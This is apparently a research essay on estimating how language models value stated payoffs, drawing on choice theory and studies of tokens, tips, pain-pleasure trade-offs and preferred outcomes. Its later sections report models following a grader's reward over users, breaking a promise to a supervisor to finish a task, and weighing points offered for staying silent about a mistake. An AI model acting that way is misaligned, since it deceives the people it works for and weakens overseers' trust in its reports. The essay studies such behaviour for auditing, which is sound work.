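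P(X) = H( λ · (V(X) − V(Y)) / (V(best) − V(worst)) )

where V is the person's valuation, best and worst are the extreme outcomes in the pair, H is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic, and λ measures precision. If value is proportional to money, or to a power of money, multiplying every outcome by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. The choice probabilities do not change.

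The formula needs adapting for two sure payoffs, such as 12 and 7 points. The range between them is their difference, so the fraction would equal 1 for every pair. Wilcox does not apply the formula where one option is plainly better, and the range R has to come from a wider context, such as the other payoffs in the prompt. If value is proportional to points, the log-odds are λ · (m₁ − m₂)/R, and the analyst's estimate of the temperature is R/λ, which is the range in the prompt divided by a constant.

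Suppose λ is 8 and the prompt says that tasks pay between 0 and 20 points. When the agent chooses between 12 and 7 points, its log-odds of taking the larger payoff are 2, so it takes the 12 points 88% of the time and its estimated temperature is 2.5 points. Multiplying both payoffs and the stated range by ten leaves the agent's choices unchanged but raises the estimate to 25 points. If the two payoffs stay at 12 and 7 but the prompt says that tasks pay up to 100 points, the agent takes the 12 points only 60% of the time, and the estimate is 12.5 points.

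The main sign that an agent judges payoffs against their range is that its choices stay the same when every payoff is multiplied by the same number. A logarithmic mapping also produces this result, because the difference between two payoffs on a logarithmic scale depends only on their ratio. Adding 100 points to every payoff in the prompt distinguishes the two mappings. An agent that judges payoffs against their range chooses as it did before, but on a logarithmic scale the difference between payoffs of 12 and 7 falls from 0.54 to 0.05, so the agent's preference almost disappears.

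How many points honest reporting is worth to the agent depends on what the range of payoffs affects. In Wilcox's model, the range scales the noise, so it cannot change when two options are equally good. If the range instead changes the value of a point, while the value of honest reporting stays fixed, honest reporting that was worth 5 points becomes worth 50 when every payoff in the prompt is ten times larger. The two possibilities predict the same choices between amounts of points and differ only when the agent weighs points against something else.

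One remedy, suggested by contextual utility, is to divide each payoff difference by the range R and report λ instead of a temperature τ in points. Helzner cites Wilcox's warning to support his own scale from 0 to 1. But dividing by the range is correct only if the agent judges payoffs relative to that range. If the agent values points on a fixed linear scale, its true λ is R/τ, so multiplying the payoffs by ten makes it look ten times more precise.

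Wilcox's evidence comes from 80 people choosing among gambles that paid between £0 and £30. He fitted several models of noise to choices from two sets of outcomes and used them to predict choices from a third set, which left out the £0 outcome. This was a hard test because people made the safer choice 76% of the time in the first two sets but only 38% of the time in the third. Contextual utility predicted the third set significantly better than any of its three rivals, but it did not fit the original choices convincingly better than two of them did. As Sung and Wincelberg report, its guarantee about risk aversion holds for gambles over three fixed outcomes, but Apesteguia and Ballester showed in 2018 that it fails when there are more.

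Wilcox concludes that if people judge payoffs against the range, larger payoffs may do little to strengthen an incentive, and narrowing the range may do more. For the same reason, offering a thousand points instead of ten might not produce sharper choices in an experiment.

### Responses that ignore the points

Wilcox assumes that when one option is plainly better, people answer at random in some fixed share of cases, which he calls a tremble. A language model could do something similar more often, choosing the option with more points in some responses and choosing regardless of points in others. If the points have no effect on a share p of the responses, and those responses split evenly between the two options, the model chooses the better option with probability 1 − p/2, whatever the difference in payoffs.

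With p at one half, the agent picks the better option 75% of the time, so the log-odds are 1.1 whatever the difference in points. The estimated temperature is 0.91 for a difference of 1 point and 9.1 for a difference of 10. Neither estimate describes the agent, whose responses either always pick the better option or ignore the points.

The error is harder to see if the attentive responses are noisy too. If their temperature is 1 point, the estimate is 2.1 at a difference of 1 point, 4.6 at 5 points and 9.1 at 10 points. The mixture also makes real changes in temperature harder to detect. If the temperature of the attentive responses doubles, the estimate at a difference of 5 points rises only from 4.6 to 5.5.

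In the data, the half-attentive agent's curve levels off below 100%. An agent that always gives the promise a 50% chance has half the slope, but it still takes the larger payoff almost every time once the difference is big enough. A softmax agent's log-odds also add up, which provides another check. If it takes 10 points over 9 and 9 points over 8 with probability 75% each, it should take 10 over 8 with probability 90%. The half-attentive agent still takes 10 over 8 with probability 75%.

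Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, discusses the same difficulty in data pooled from many people. If 60% of choices are for option A, everybody might choose A with probability 0.6, or 60% of people might always choose A and the rest always choose B. In one experiment on snacks, 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's and 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks. A single softmax rule would then predict 88% for KitKat over fruit snacks, but the actual figure was 61%. Si shows that four groups of people with different fixed rankings, and no randomness, would reproduce all three percentages.

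Mixtures cannot explain every pattern. If 90% of people choose A over B and 90% choose B over C, then at least 80% make both choices. Anyone among them with a consistent ranking also prefers A to C, so a share of only 60% for A over C would need another explanation, such as a comparison that people find unusually difficult.

A single agent can also be a mixture. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* reports a model that divided the choices of each of two representative rats into three regimes. The regimes differed mainly in how strongly the stimulus affected the choice, which is consistent with the rats being more engaged at some times than at others.

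When the agent ignores the stated points in some responses, the effect on the indifference point depends on how often it reports in those responses. If it reports in half of them, the indifference point doesn't change. If it reports in most of them because it still favours honesty, there may be no indifference point. Once the agent reports in more than half of all responses regardless of the points offered, no offer can produce an even split between reporting and silence.

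### Switching points that differ between prompts

An agent can be perfectly consistent within each prompt and still look noisy when an analyst pools results across prompts. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) notes that choices can vary because people differ or because one agent's preferences vary between occasions. For a language model, the occasion may be a scenario or wording.

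Suppose an auditor offers points for silence in five scenarios, and the agent switches sharply from reporting to silence at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 points respectively. Within a scenario it never wavers, so its temperature is zero. The pooled results look like this:

| Points offered for silence | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reports | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

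A logistic curve fitted to these percentages has a temperature of about 1.65 points, all of which comes from differences between scenarios.

If the agent is noisy within each prompt as well, an approximation by Zeger and colleagues gives the size of the error. *Multilevel logistic regression modelling to quantify variation in malaria prevalence in Ethiopia* uses it to relate effects within a survey cluster to effects across the whole population. In terms of temperatures measured in points, it becomes

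pooled τ ≈ √(τ² + 0.35 · s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the switching points, which the approximation takes to follow a normal distribution. An agent with a temperature of 0.5 points within each prompt and switching points that vary by 2 points has a pooled temperature of about 1.3.

The bias always raises the estimate. When it is present, repeated answers to one prompt agree with one another much more than answers to different prompts do. A tendency to choose a particular position or label can cause the same bias in choices between points. A constant tendency does not change the slope, but one that varies from prompt to prompt shifts each prompt's curve by a different amount, which flattens the pooled curve.

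Whether this is an error depends on what the pooled curve is used for. The curve correctly predicts how often the agent will report in a scenario drawn at random from the same collection, but it does not measure how much the agent's answer would vary if someone asked the same question again.

### A mapping that changes between audits

Two audits can be compared only if a point is worth the same to the agent in both. If an update makes the agent more sceptical of promises, so that q falls from 0.8 to 0.4, its estimated temperature doubles, although its choices are no more random for a given difference in expected reward. The error can also hide a real change. If an update doubled both the agent's temperature and its interest in points, for example by training it to attend to scores, the slope would stay the same and the auditor would conclude that the temperature had not changed.

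Choices between points can reveal a change in the shape of the mapping, although they cannot separate a change in κ from a change in temperature. Suppose the agent has a straight-line mapping at the first audit and a square-root mapping at the second, with a temperature of 1 both times. At the first audit, choices between 1 and 4 points and choices between 100 and 103 points both give a temperature estimate of 1. At the second, they give estimates of 3 and about 20. A change in temperature alone would have multiplied both estimates by the same number.

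### Which claims each error harms

In the table, an absolute temperature is one stated in units of operative reward, and a price is the number of points at which the agent is indifferent.

| Error | Absolute temperature | Comparison over time | Price of an unknown option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant lean towards a position or label | Unharmed if the fit includes an intercept | Temperatures unharmed | Wrong by a/b points unless the lean is balanced out |
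| Constant factor or doubt | Wrong by a factor of 1/κ or 1/q | Unharmed if the factor stays the same | Correct in promised points, but misstates operative reward |
| Diminishing value | Rises with the size of the payoffs | Unharmed if the payoffs and mapping stay the same | Order correct, ratios wrong |
| Payoffs judged against the range | Rises with the range | Unharmed if the range stays the same | Unharmed if the range affects only noise, otherwise rises with the range |
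| Some responses ignore the points | Rises with the payoff difference | Harmed, even if the share of such responses stays the same | May not exist |
| Switching points differ between prompts | Too high | Harmed, because the spread can change or mask a real change | An average that may fit no single prompt |
| Mapping changes between audits | Each audit has its own error | Harmed in either direction | A change in price may reflect only a change in the value of points |

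## Whether a language model takes a stated payoff as its reward

The invented agents in the last section had known mappings from stated payoffs to reward. For a real language model, we know neither the mapping nor why the model responds to points at all. A prompt that says "You receive 10 points" doesn't add points to any account. The model may still choose 12 points over 7 every time, and it could do so for several reasons, only some of which would make points a good measure for its other choices.

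### Six readings of "You receive 10 points"

| What the model takes the points to be | Slope in choices between amounts of points | Behaviour outside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Something it wants | Positive, and similar under any clear wording | Gives up other things for points and works harder to get them |
| The goal it was told to pursue | Steep while the instruction stands, reversed if the prompt asks for the lowest score | No change once the instruction is gone |
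| A sum with a right answer | Almost infinite for easy sums, whatever the points stand for | No change |
| Part of a fiction | Depends on the character the model is playing | No change outside the story |
| A promise that may not be kept | Flatter the less credible the promise is | Makes an effort only as far as it believes the offer |
| Noise beside what its training rewarded | Near zero, so that position or label decides | No change, unless the points hint at what a grader will score |

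An agent that wants points, an agent that obeys an instruction to score and an agent that only compares numbers all behave alike when choosing between two amounts of points. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something other than the amounts. An instruction to finish with the lowest score should reverse the obedient agent's choices. Giving the points to a stranger, or making them exchangeable for something harmful, should affect an agent that cares about outcomes but not one that only compares numbers. Offering points for staying silent about a mistake shows whether the agent will give anything up for them.

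A model may also interpret the stated payoff differently from one response to the next. Its choices would then be a mixture of those made under each interpretation, with the distortions that mixing causes.

### Induced value theory

Experimental economists had the same problem with people. To test a theory of markets, they needed subjects to value an abstract commodity at amounts the experimenter had chosen, whatever the subjects' private tastes. Vernon Smith described the solution in *Experimental economics* (1976): pay people according to what they do in the experiment. If the experimenter will pay a buyer $5 for each unit of an otherwise worthless commodity, a unit should be worth $5 to that buyer.

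Healy's university course *ExpEcon Methods* lists the conditions from Smith's 1982 restatement of the theory. Subjects must always prefer more money to less (nonsatiation). The payment must depend on the subject's actions in a way the subject understands (saliency), which rules out a flat fee for turning up. The payment must also outweigh other motives, such as avoiding the effort of thinking (dominance). Smith added that subjects should see only their own payoffs (privacy) and that results should carry over outside the laboratory (parallelism).

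The experimenter doesn't need to know how much a subject enjoys money. If action a earns M(a) and the subject's utility u rises with money, the action with the highest u(M(a)) is also the action with the highest M(a). Trade-offs work out too. If earnings depend on two quantities x and y, the rate at which the subject will exchange one for the other is

(u′ · ∂M/∂x) / (u′ · ∂M/∂y) = (∂M/∂x) / (∂M/∂y)

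where u′ is the extra utility from one more dollar. It cancels, so the experimenter controls the exchange rate without measuring u.

The scale of u does not cancel for an agent that chooses partly at random, because doubling u doubles the log-odds of every choice. So even an experiment that meets every condition can determine which option is best and which options are equally good, but not the temperature.

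A prompt can easily meet half of the saliency condition by stating exactly what each option pays. The payment must also be real. Smith writes that an experimental subject has a right to claim money from the experimenter. Without that right, the subject would have no more reason to buy the commodity than an investor would have to buy Chrysler stock that carried no claim on the company's earnings and assets. A language model normally has no such right, and it loses its points when the conversation ends.

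Nonsatiation is a matter of degree, and choices at high payoffs can test it. Leaving other people's payoffs out of a prompt may not ensure privacy, because a model trained to serve users may assume that somebody else benefits from its points.

Whether a prompt meets the dominance condition depends on the choice it offers. When a model picks between 12 points and 7, it has little other reason to prefer either option, so even a weak preference for more points may decide the choice. When the prompt offers points for hiding a mistake, the points compete with whatever the model learned about honesty in training. The auditor wants to measure how the model weighs the two, so the points have to matter without determining the choice in advance. No wording can guarantee parallelism, so establishing it requires comparing the model's behaviour inside and outside the game.

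### Choices between amounts of tokens

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) at Rethink Priorities tested how recent models treat a payoff with no meaning of its own in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They told models that the models were playing a choice game for tokens, an invented currency unrelated to the tokens of text. The models chose between a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers offered each of the eleven sure payments 50 times.

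The result is a certainty equivalent, the sure payment that the model finds exactly as good as the gamble. It is an indifference point, and for a mapping f it solves

f(CE) = ½ · f(20) + ½ · f(0)

The certainty equivalent is 10 tokens with a straight-line mapping but only 5 with a square-root mapping, where the second ten tokens add less than the first ten. A lower certainty equivalent means more caution. Because the sure payments rise in whole tokens, a model that chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 has an estimated certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral here.

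OpenAI's full-size models moved towards that figure over time, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues also varied the wording, the order of the options and the response format for four recent models. The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 moved by less than 0.2 tokens, leaving aside the most variable fifth of the rewordings. Claude Opus 5's moved by between 0.4 and 1.5 tokens. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its measures are spreads, and Opus 5 has the largest.)

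Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are steadier because they increasingly calculate the average payoffs and pick the larger one. This fits the behavior of older models, which came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure payments together or could reason before answering, since both make the calculation easier. If they are right, the models mostly treat the tokens as an arithmetic problem with a right answer. Most frontier models also switched abruptly from one option to the other, which left little slope from which to estimate a temperature.

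Some results also suggest that the model was following instructions. In some realistic scenarios, such as a decision about agricultural policy, most of the instability came from adding a sentence stating that the model's goal was to maximise the quantity in question. A model already trying to maximise that quantity would have had no reason to change its answer.

### Tokens that stand for something

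A model that only compares numbers should choose the same way regardless of who gets the tokens or what the tokens buy. Mikaelson and colleagues tested nine models, varying both. When no consequence was attached to the tokens, five of the nine treated tokens for themselves, for another AI and for a human differently, and all five were at least as cautious for the human as for anyone else. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person.

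The experimenters then told the models in the prompts what the final number of tokens would determine. For an AI recipient, that number set either how many extra GPU cores the AI would get or how strongly its future responses would be steered towards helpful and aligned behaviour. For a human recipient, each token was worth $10. The experimenters did not deliver these consequences or try to convince the models that they would.

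By the paper's count, eight of the nine models responded to at least one consequence, and GPT-5.6 responded to none. Among the 42 comparisons with usable data, 20 showed a reliable shift, and 18 of those were towards caution. Most models responded to only some of the consequences. Gemini 3.8 Flash did not respond to GPU cores or steering but became 0.67 tokens more cautious when a person stood to gain money. Opus 5 responded to both AI consequences but not to the money, perhaps because it was already very cautious on behalf of people. Whenever the effects of steering and GPU cores could be told apart, steering had the larger effect. Qwen3-8B had the largest raw shifts, but its choices under the AI consequences were too irregular to give a valid certainty equivalent.

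The shifts are evidence against a purely arithmetical reading for most of these models, but they don't show that a token had become worth more. If the mapping is a straight line, the certainty equivalent is 10 tokens whether κ is 0.1 or 100, because κ appears on both sides of the equation and cancels. Even if tokens became worth a hundred times more to a model once they bought GPU cores, its certainty equivalent would stay the same. GPT-5.6's lack of response is therefore compatible with either no change in κ or a large one. A shift towards the sure payment means the mapping has become more curved, or the model favours safe options whenever something seems to be at stake. Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate attitudes to risk from the diminishing value of tokens, and they remain agnostic about whether any model took the consequences as real.

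Given this finding, a mapping calibrated with bare tokens may not hold for tokens that buy something. The same models, except two smaller ones, also grew more cautious as dollar stakes rose.

Models can also differ in whether they treat a described quantity as worth having. One scenario offered an AI either a guaranteed share of decisions it could make without human review or a gamble with equal chances of 80% and 10%. In sample responses, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol worked out that the gamble averaged 45% and took it over a guaranteed 34%. Opus 5 took a guaranteed 14% instead of the gamble, writing "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake". Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that written explanations don't always match what drives a model's choice, but an auditor who assumed that autonomy had a known positive value would misread Opus 5's answer as an error or noise.

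### Money for correct answers

Offering a model a tip tests whether a payoff changes its behaviour when there are no amounts to compare. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) added offers and threats to difficult exam questions. They gave five models 198 doctoral-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. They used a plain baseline prompt and eight others, including tips of $1,000 and $1 trillion, a threat to punch the model and a threat to kick a puppy. Each model answered each question 25 times per prompt at a sampling temperature of 1.

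Neither tips nor threats had a meaningful overall effect. Of the 40 comparisons with the baseline on each benchmark, 5 were statistically significant on GPQA and 10 on MMLU-Pro, and some of these were drops in accuracy. The largest drops came from a forwarded email that threatened to shut the model down, because two Gemini models discussed the email instead of answering the question. One prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by nearly 10 percentage points. It promised $1 billion, but it also called the model an expert and told a story about a mother with cancer, so the money may not have caused the gain.

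Accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35. These differences are weak evidence that tips help on some questions and hurt on others, because with only 25 answers per prompt, differences that large will sometimes arise by chance among thousands of comparisons.

These results come from models released between 2024 and April 2025, and exam accuracy is a crude measure of motivation. A model that already answers as well as it can can't do better when offered a trillion dollars. It also gives up nothing by trying, so the experiment doesn't test what it would give up for money.

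A model's reported motivation is a poor guide to how an offer affects its performance. In one test in *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, reported higher motivation before a task when offered money (about 85, up from about 81), but its performance fell by about 2%. The prospect of losing money raised reported motivation further, to 89, but did not significantly change performance.

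A model might also work harder for pay because it is imitating a person who would. The design of *Artificial Effort* (2026) can separate this explanation from the others. It independently varies whether the model is offered money for each correct answer and whether it is asked to simulate human behaviour. If pay matters only when the model is playing a human, its effect comes from the imitation.

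Stated payoffs may work better when they are part of the task than when they are general remarks about it. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares incentives across six tasks. Some incentives changed the task's payoffs, for example by subtracting an expected penalty in a bargaining game. Others were sentences of the kind that companies put in system prompts, such as "you are graded on accuracy". The sentences appeared to have no effect unless the task's payoffs changed too. This is consistent with a model that computes the best move from the payoffs it is given, because a general remark about grading adds nothing to that calculation. It is also a reason to state how many points each option earns rather than promise a reward for good work.

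### Preferred outcomes as incentives

An experimenter could avoid money and points by first finding out which outcomes a model prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 500 outcomes described in text, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes in both orders and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next around an average μ with standard deviation σ:

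P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve similar to the logistic. Larger models had more coherent preferences. For the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples were cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

The scale is still ambiguous, because multiplying every μ and σ by the same number leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The outcomes can also serve as reference options only if they keep their value when the model is doing something other than comparing them.

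Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted each model's utilities for saving people of various nationalities and religions, for saving animals and for political policies. These utilities predicted 94% of choices not used in the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. This outcome came from either the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three language-model judges compared work written for a top-third outcome with work written for a bottom-third one, without seeing what was at stake.

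| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| Plea for a strong effort, against none | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "World-class" writer, against a "skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7 |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3 |

The plea for effort added about 1.2 to the log-odds of winning. The preferred outcome added about 0.05, with an interval reaching only 0.14. Larger gaps in fitted utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. The models did better work when asked, so they evidently were not already at their limit. The main doubt about the tipping study was that they might have been.

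One objection is that effort was only weakly linked to the outcome. The sponsor would pay only if the model beat unknown rivals in a competition, so a little more care on an essay might hardly have changed the odds. But harmful outcomes also depended on winning, and the prospect of them lowered the quality of the essays, so what winning would bring must have affected the models' work to some extent. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid helping, so the drop in quality may reflect that training more than any general weighing of outcomes.

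According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may carry over more readily from one explicit choice to another than from choices to effort. That would help an auditor studying whether a model reports or stays silent, which is a choice, but would be a problem for one measuring how hard a model tries.

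### Beliefs about what a grader rewards

Points might also matter to a model because they resemble the scores from its training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run without safety training. It examines how far the model would follow a grader (the automated process that scores its output) against the wishes of its users or developers.

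They taught the model the grader's preference by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, rather than stating it in the prompt. The model might not believe a stated preference, or it might recognise a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. Both problems apply equally to stated payoffs. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy learned the reverse. Any difference between the two copies measures how much more weight the model gives the grader's preference than the leadership's.

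In the main test of honesty, the model had made a promise to a supervisor and could finish a coding task only by breaking it. An early-training version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late-training version, the figures were 87% and 9%. In log-odds, the effect of what the grader rewards grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2.

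Højmark and colleagues have evidence that the weight the model put on the grader changed, rather than the model's temperature. An auditor who treated the grader's approval as a fixed reward would conclude that the temperature had fallen to less than a fifth of its earlier value. The researchers ran similar comparisons on matters of coding style, some between the grader and another authority and some between two other authorities, such as users and EU law. The effect grew when the grader was involved and changed comparatively little when it was not. A fall in temperature would have enlarged every effect, except those too close to zero for the change to show.

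This matters for reference options because a model may take stated points as a hint about what its grader will score, and further training can then change the value of a point a great deal. Two transcripts from Højmark and colleagues show opposite responses to a grader's stated preference. In one, the user asked for an odd number, but metadata showed that a grader would reward even ones, and the model ignored the user. In the other, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. Both models noticed the stated reward, but it pushed only the first towards the rewarded answer. The transcripts were selected as illustrations, so they cannot show how common either response is.

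### Promises that may not be kept

An experimenter can try to remove doubt about a stated payoff by paying it. In *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) offered models a share of $100 for evidence that they were misaligned, meaning their goals conflicted with their developers' goals. In the prompt, they asked how each model would like its share spent and linked to a record of earlier payments. They sampled 14 models five times each, and only two claimed a reward. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so all five times and requested a donation to alignment research. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did so once and requested tests of its own biases. Finlinson and West carried out both requests.

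The other models may have reported nothing because they considered themselves aligned, so their lack of reports does not show that they doubted the offer. The trial runs, which had a notice at the top of the prompt that nobody would pay the reward, are more telling. Finlinson and West report that the models appeared to behave much the same with and without the notice. They didn't publish a formal comparison, but if the result holds, the models were responding to the request and not to the money.

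Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that if experiments lead AIs to expect an endless variety of invented situations, the AIs will have reason to doubt every situation, including a genuine offer of payment. It proposes that developers not fake the kinds of deals they may later want to make in earnest, and that they reserve a particular string of text for statements that are always true. It also proposes that they promise to compensate any AI that loses out by helping them, especially if they had deceived it.

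Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules for a developer. Only a few administrators could use the "honesty tags", software would remove the tags from everyone else's messages, and a compliance officer would publish quarterly reports. Forethought acknowledges that a model might treat the policy itself as fictional, and that strict honesty would limit the experiments researchers can run. It presents the draft as a rough research note. Neither document tests whether models would trust such a policy.

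A model's doubt that it will receive a stated payoff could distort measurement by flattening the slope, and this doubt may grow from one generation of models to the next as accounts of promised rewards that were never delivered enter the training data. This concern applies only to payoffs that extend beyond the game. If a prompt says that Option A scores 12 points and promises nothing else, the points are awarded within the game and the model has no outside reward to doubt.

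### When following instructions is enough

Points can be useful even if the model doesn't want them, because operative reward is whatever explains the agent's choices, and obedience can explain them as well as desire can. Induced value theory likewise doesn't depend on why subjects like money. If a prompt tells the model to finish with as many points as possible and the model complies, differences in points drive its choices within that task, and the slope measures how reliably it picks the better option there. That may be enough for someone who plans to use the model for similar scored tasks.

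Obedience may even be a steadier basis than any liking for imaginary money. Developers train models heavily to follow instructions, whereas such a liking would be a by-product that nobody is trying to preserve. But developers often release updates to change how models follow instructions, and that would change κ.

The difficulties begin when the points compete with something the prompt has not scored. Suppose an agent gets 2 more units of operative reward from reporting a mistake than from staying silent. Under a mild instruction to score well, a point might be worth 0.4 units, so the agent would be indifferent when silence earns 5 points. Under an instruction to maximise points above all else, a point might be worth 2 units, so the agent would be indifferent when silence earns 1 point. The agent values honesty equally in both cases, but the more forceful instruction makes each point worth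 more. The number of points at which the agent becomes indifferent therefore means little unless we also know how the instruction was worded.

A more serious possibility is that the instruction affects only choices between numbers. If the agent from the first audit weighed points as heavily against honesty as it does against other points, it would report half the time when silence earned 5 points. If it still reports 88 times in 100, points don't matter to it in that choice, and the slope from the points-only game can't be used to measure how much it cares about reporting.

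## Choosing points, money or described outcomes as the reference

To find out how much an agent cares about honest reporting, an auditor has to offer it something for staying silent. The offer can be points, money, or an outcome described in words, such as free time or a shutdown.

Points come in exact amounts and have no fixed meaning outside the prompt, so they carry few associations. But people normally try to raise a score, so a model may read any mention of points as an order to collect as many as possible. Money also comes in exact amounts, but models learn from human writing about money, which is full of bribes, bargains and swindles. A money payoff also needs a named recipient. If a prompt offers €10 without one, the model has to guess, and the token experiments showed that a model's choices can depend on who receives the payoff.

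A described outcome might matter to a model in a way that points do not. But it may also trigger trained behaviour unrelated to weighing options, such as refusing to discuss self-harm. It also lacks a unit, because "mild" and "intense" don't specify how many times worse one pain is than the other.

### Points against pain and pleasure

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had nine language models play a game in which the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. According to the prompt, the goal is to maximise points, but picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain". The pain is either ranked from 1 to 10 or labelled from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In a second version, 3 is painless and picking 2 brings pleasure. The model can therefore give up one point to avoid the pain in the first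 version or gain the pleasure in the second.

Each model answered every version 50 times at a sampling temperature of 1. The table shows how much the log-odds of picking 3 changed with each step up the numerical scales.

| | Per level of pain | Per level of pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.79 | Flat, always picks 3 |
| GPT-4o | −1.61 | −1.04 |
| Command R+ | −1.46 | −0.32 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.18 | −1.00 |
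| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.86 | −0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.11 | Flat |
| Claude 3 Opus | Flat, avoids pain | −0.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Flat, avoids pain | Flat, picks 3 |
| PaLM 2 | Flat, avoids pain | Flat, picks 3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked option 3 in all 50 runs at each of pain levels 1 and 2, in 15 runs at level 3, and in only 3 of the 350 runs at higher levels. Based on these counts and the slope, it would pick option 3 half the time at about level 2.9, which is its switching point. A gradual change like this gives both a slope and a switching point. GPT-4o mini has a slope but no switching point on the scale, because it mostly avoided the pain even at level 1.

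On the verbal scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always picked 3 for pain up to "mild", picked it 9 times in 50 for "moderate" pain, and never picked it for anything worse. The best-fitting slope for such a sharp switch is infinite, so we learn that one point is worth slightly less to the model than avoiding moderate pain, but not how random its choices are.

If a model's choice stays the same as the stated pain increases, we can't work out how many points it would give up to avoid a given amount of pain. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up the point to avoid even level 1 pain, so we can conclude at most that it values the point less than avoiding the mildest pain offered. Llama 3.1 405B always picked 3 on the verbal scale, even when the pain was excruciating, so we can conclude only that it values the point more than avoiding excruciating pain. Both conclusions assume that the model was weighing pain against points,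 but Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training may make some models avoid any pain, however slight.

Refusals also make the slopes harder to interpret. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 39 of 50 runs when the prompt offered "intense" pleasure and in all 50 when it offered "extremely intense" pleasure. Some of its refusals mentioned addiction. The analysis counted a refusal as a choice against points, so the model's slope of −0.82 on the verbal pleasure scale partly reflects how often it refused to play.

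Verbal labels may not even have a reliable order. Command R+ mostly avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating". An experimenter who assumed the last label was the worst would have read this as noise.

### What the instruction to maximise adds

When no pain or pleasure was on offer, all nine models picked 3 in all 50 runs. Keeling and colleagues take this as a sign that points motivate the models, but the models would have made the same choices if they were only following the prompt's instruction to maximise points.

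The instruction also affects what the switching point means. Let κ be the operative reward of one point, g the operative reward of doing what the prompt calls the goal, and d the operative reward of avoiding one level of pain. At pain level p, the log-odds of picking 3 over 2 are

(κ + g − d·p) / τ

The model switches at p = (κ + g)/d, so the switching point depends on both the value of a point (κ) and the value of obeying the instruction (g). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the slope of −2.79 and the switching point of 2.9 imply that (κ + g)/τ is about 8, where τ is the model's temperature. The temperature is 1/8 of a point if all of this comes from the point itself, and 1/4 of a point if half comes from the instruction. If all of it comes from the instruction, the point is worth nothing and the temperature can't be expressed in points.

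The game can't separate these cases because picking 3 always earns one point more than picking 2. An experimenter could vary that difference while keeping the instruction the same. If 3 earned 10 points and the switching point did not move, the model would be responding to which option scores highest rather than to the number of points.

The instruction can determine the result, because a model that treats the goal as binding will pick 3 at every level of pleasure, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Its choices then don't show how it would weigh points against pleasure if it were free to choose. Keeling and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness explains Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices.

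### Tracing the choice inside a model

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) studied the activations of Gemma-2-9B-it, a small open-weight model from Google, while it processed prompts from the same game. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes and passes on. The study covered the first 16 of the model's 42 layers.

A simple linear classifier could tell pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from the earliest layers. This is less impressive because the prompts contain different words, and a classifier that only counted words scored 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A linear fit on the activations at the last token of the prompt explained up to 80% of the variation in the stated level of pain and 83% for pleasure, although Bianco and Shiller measured this on the same prompts they used for fitting.

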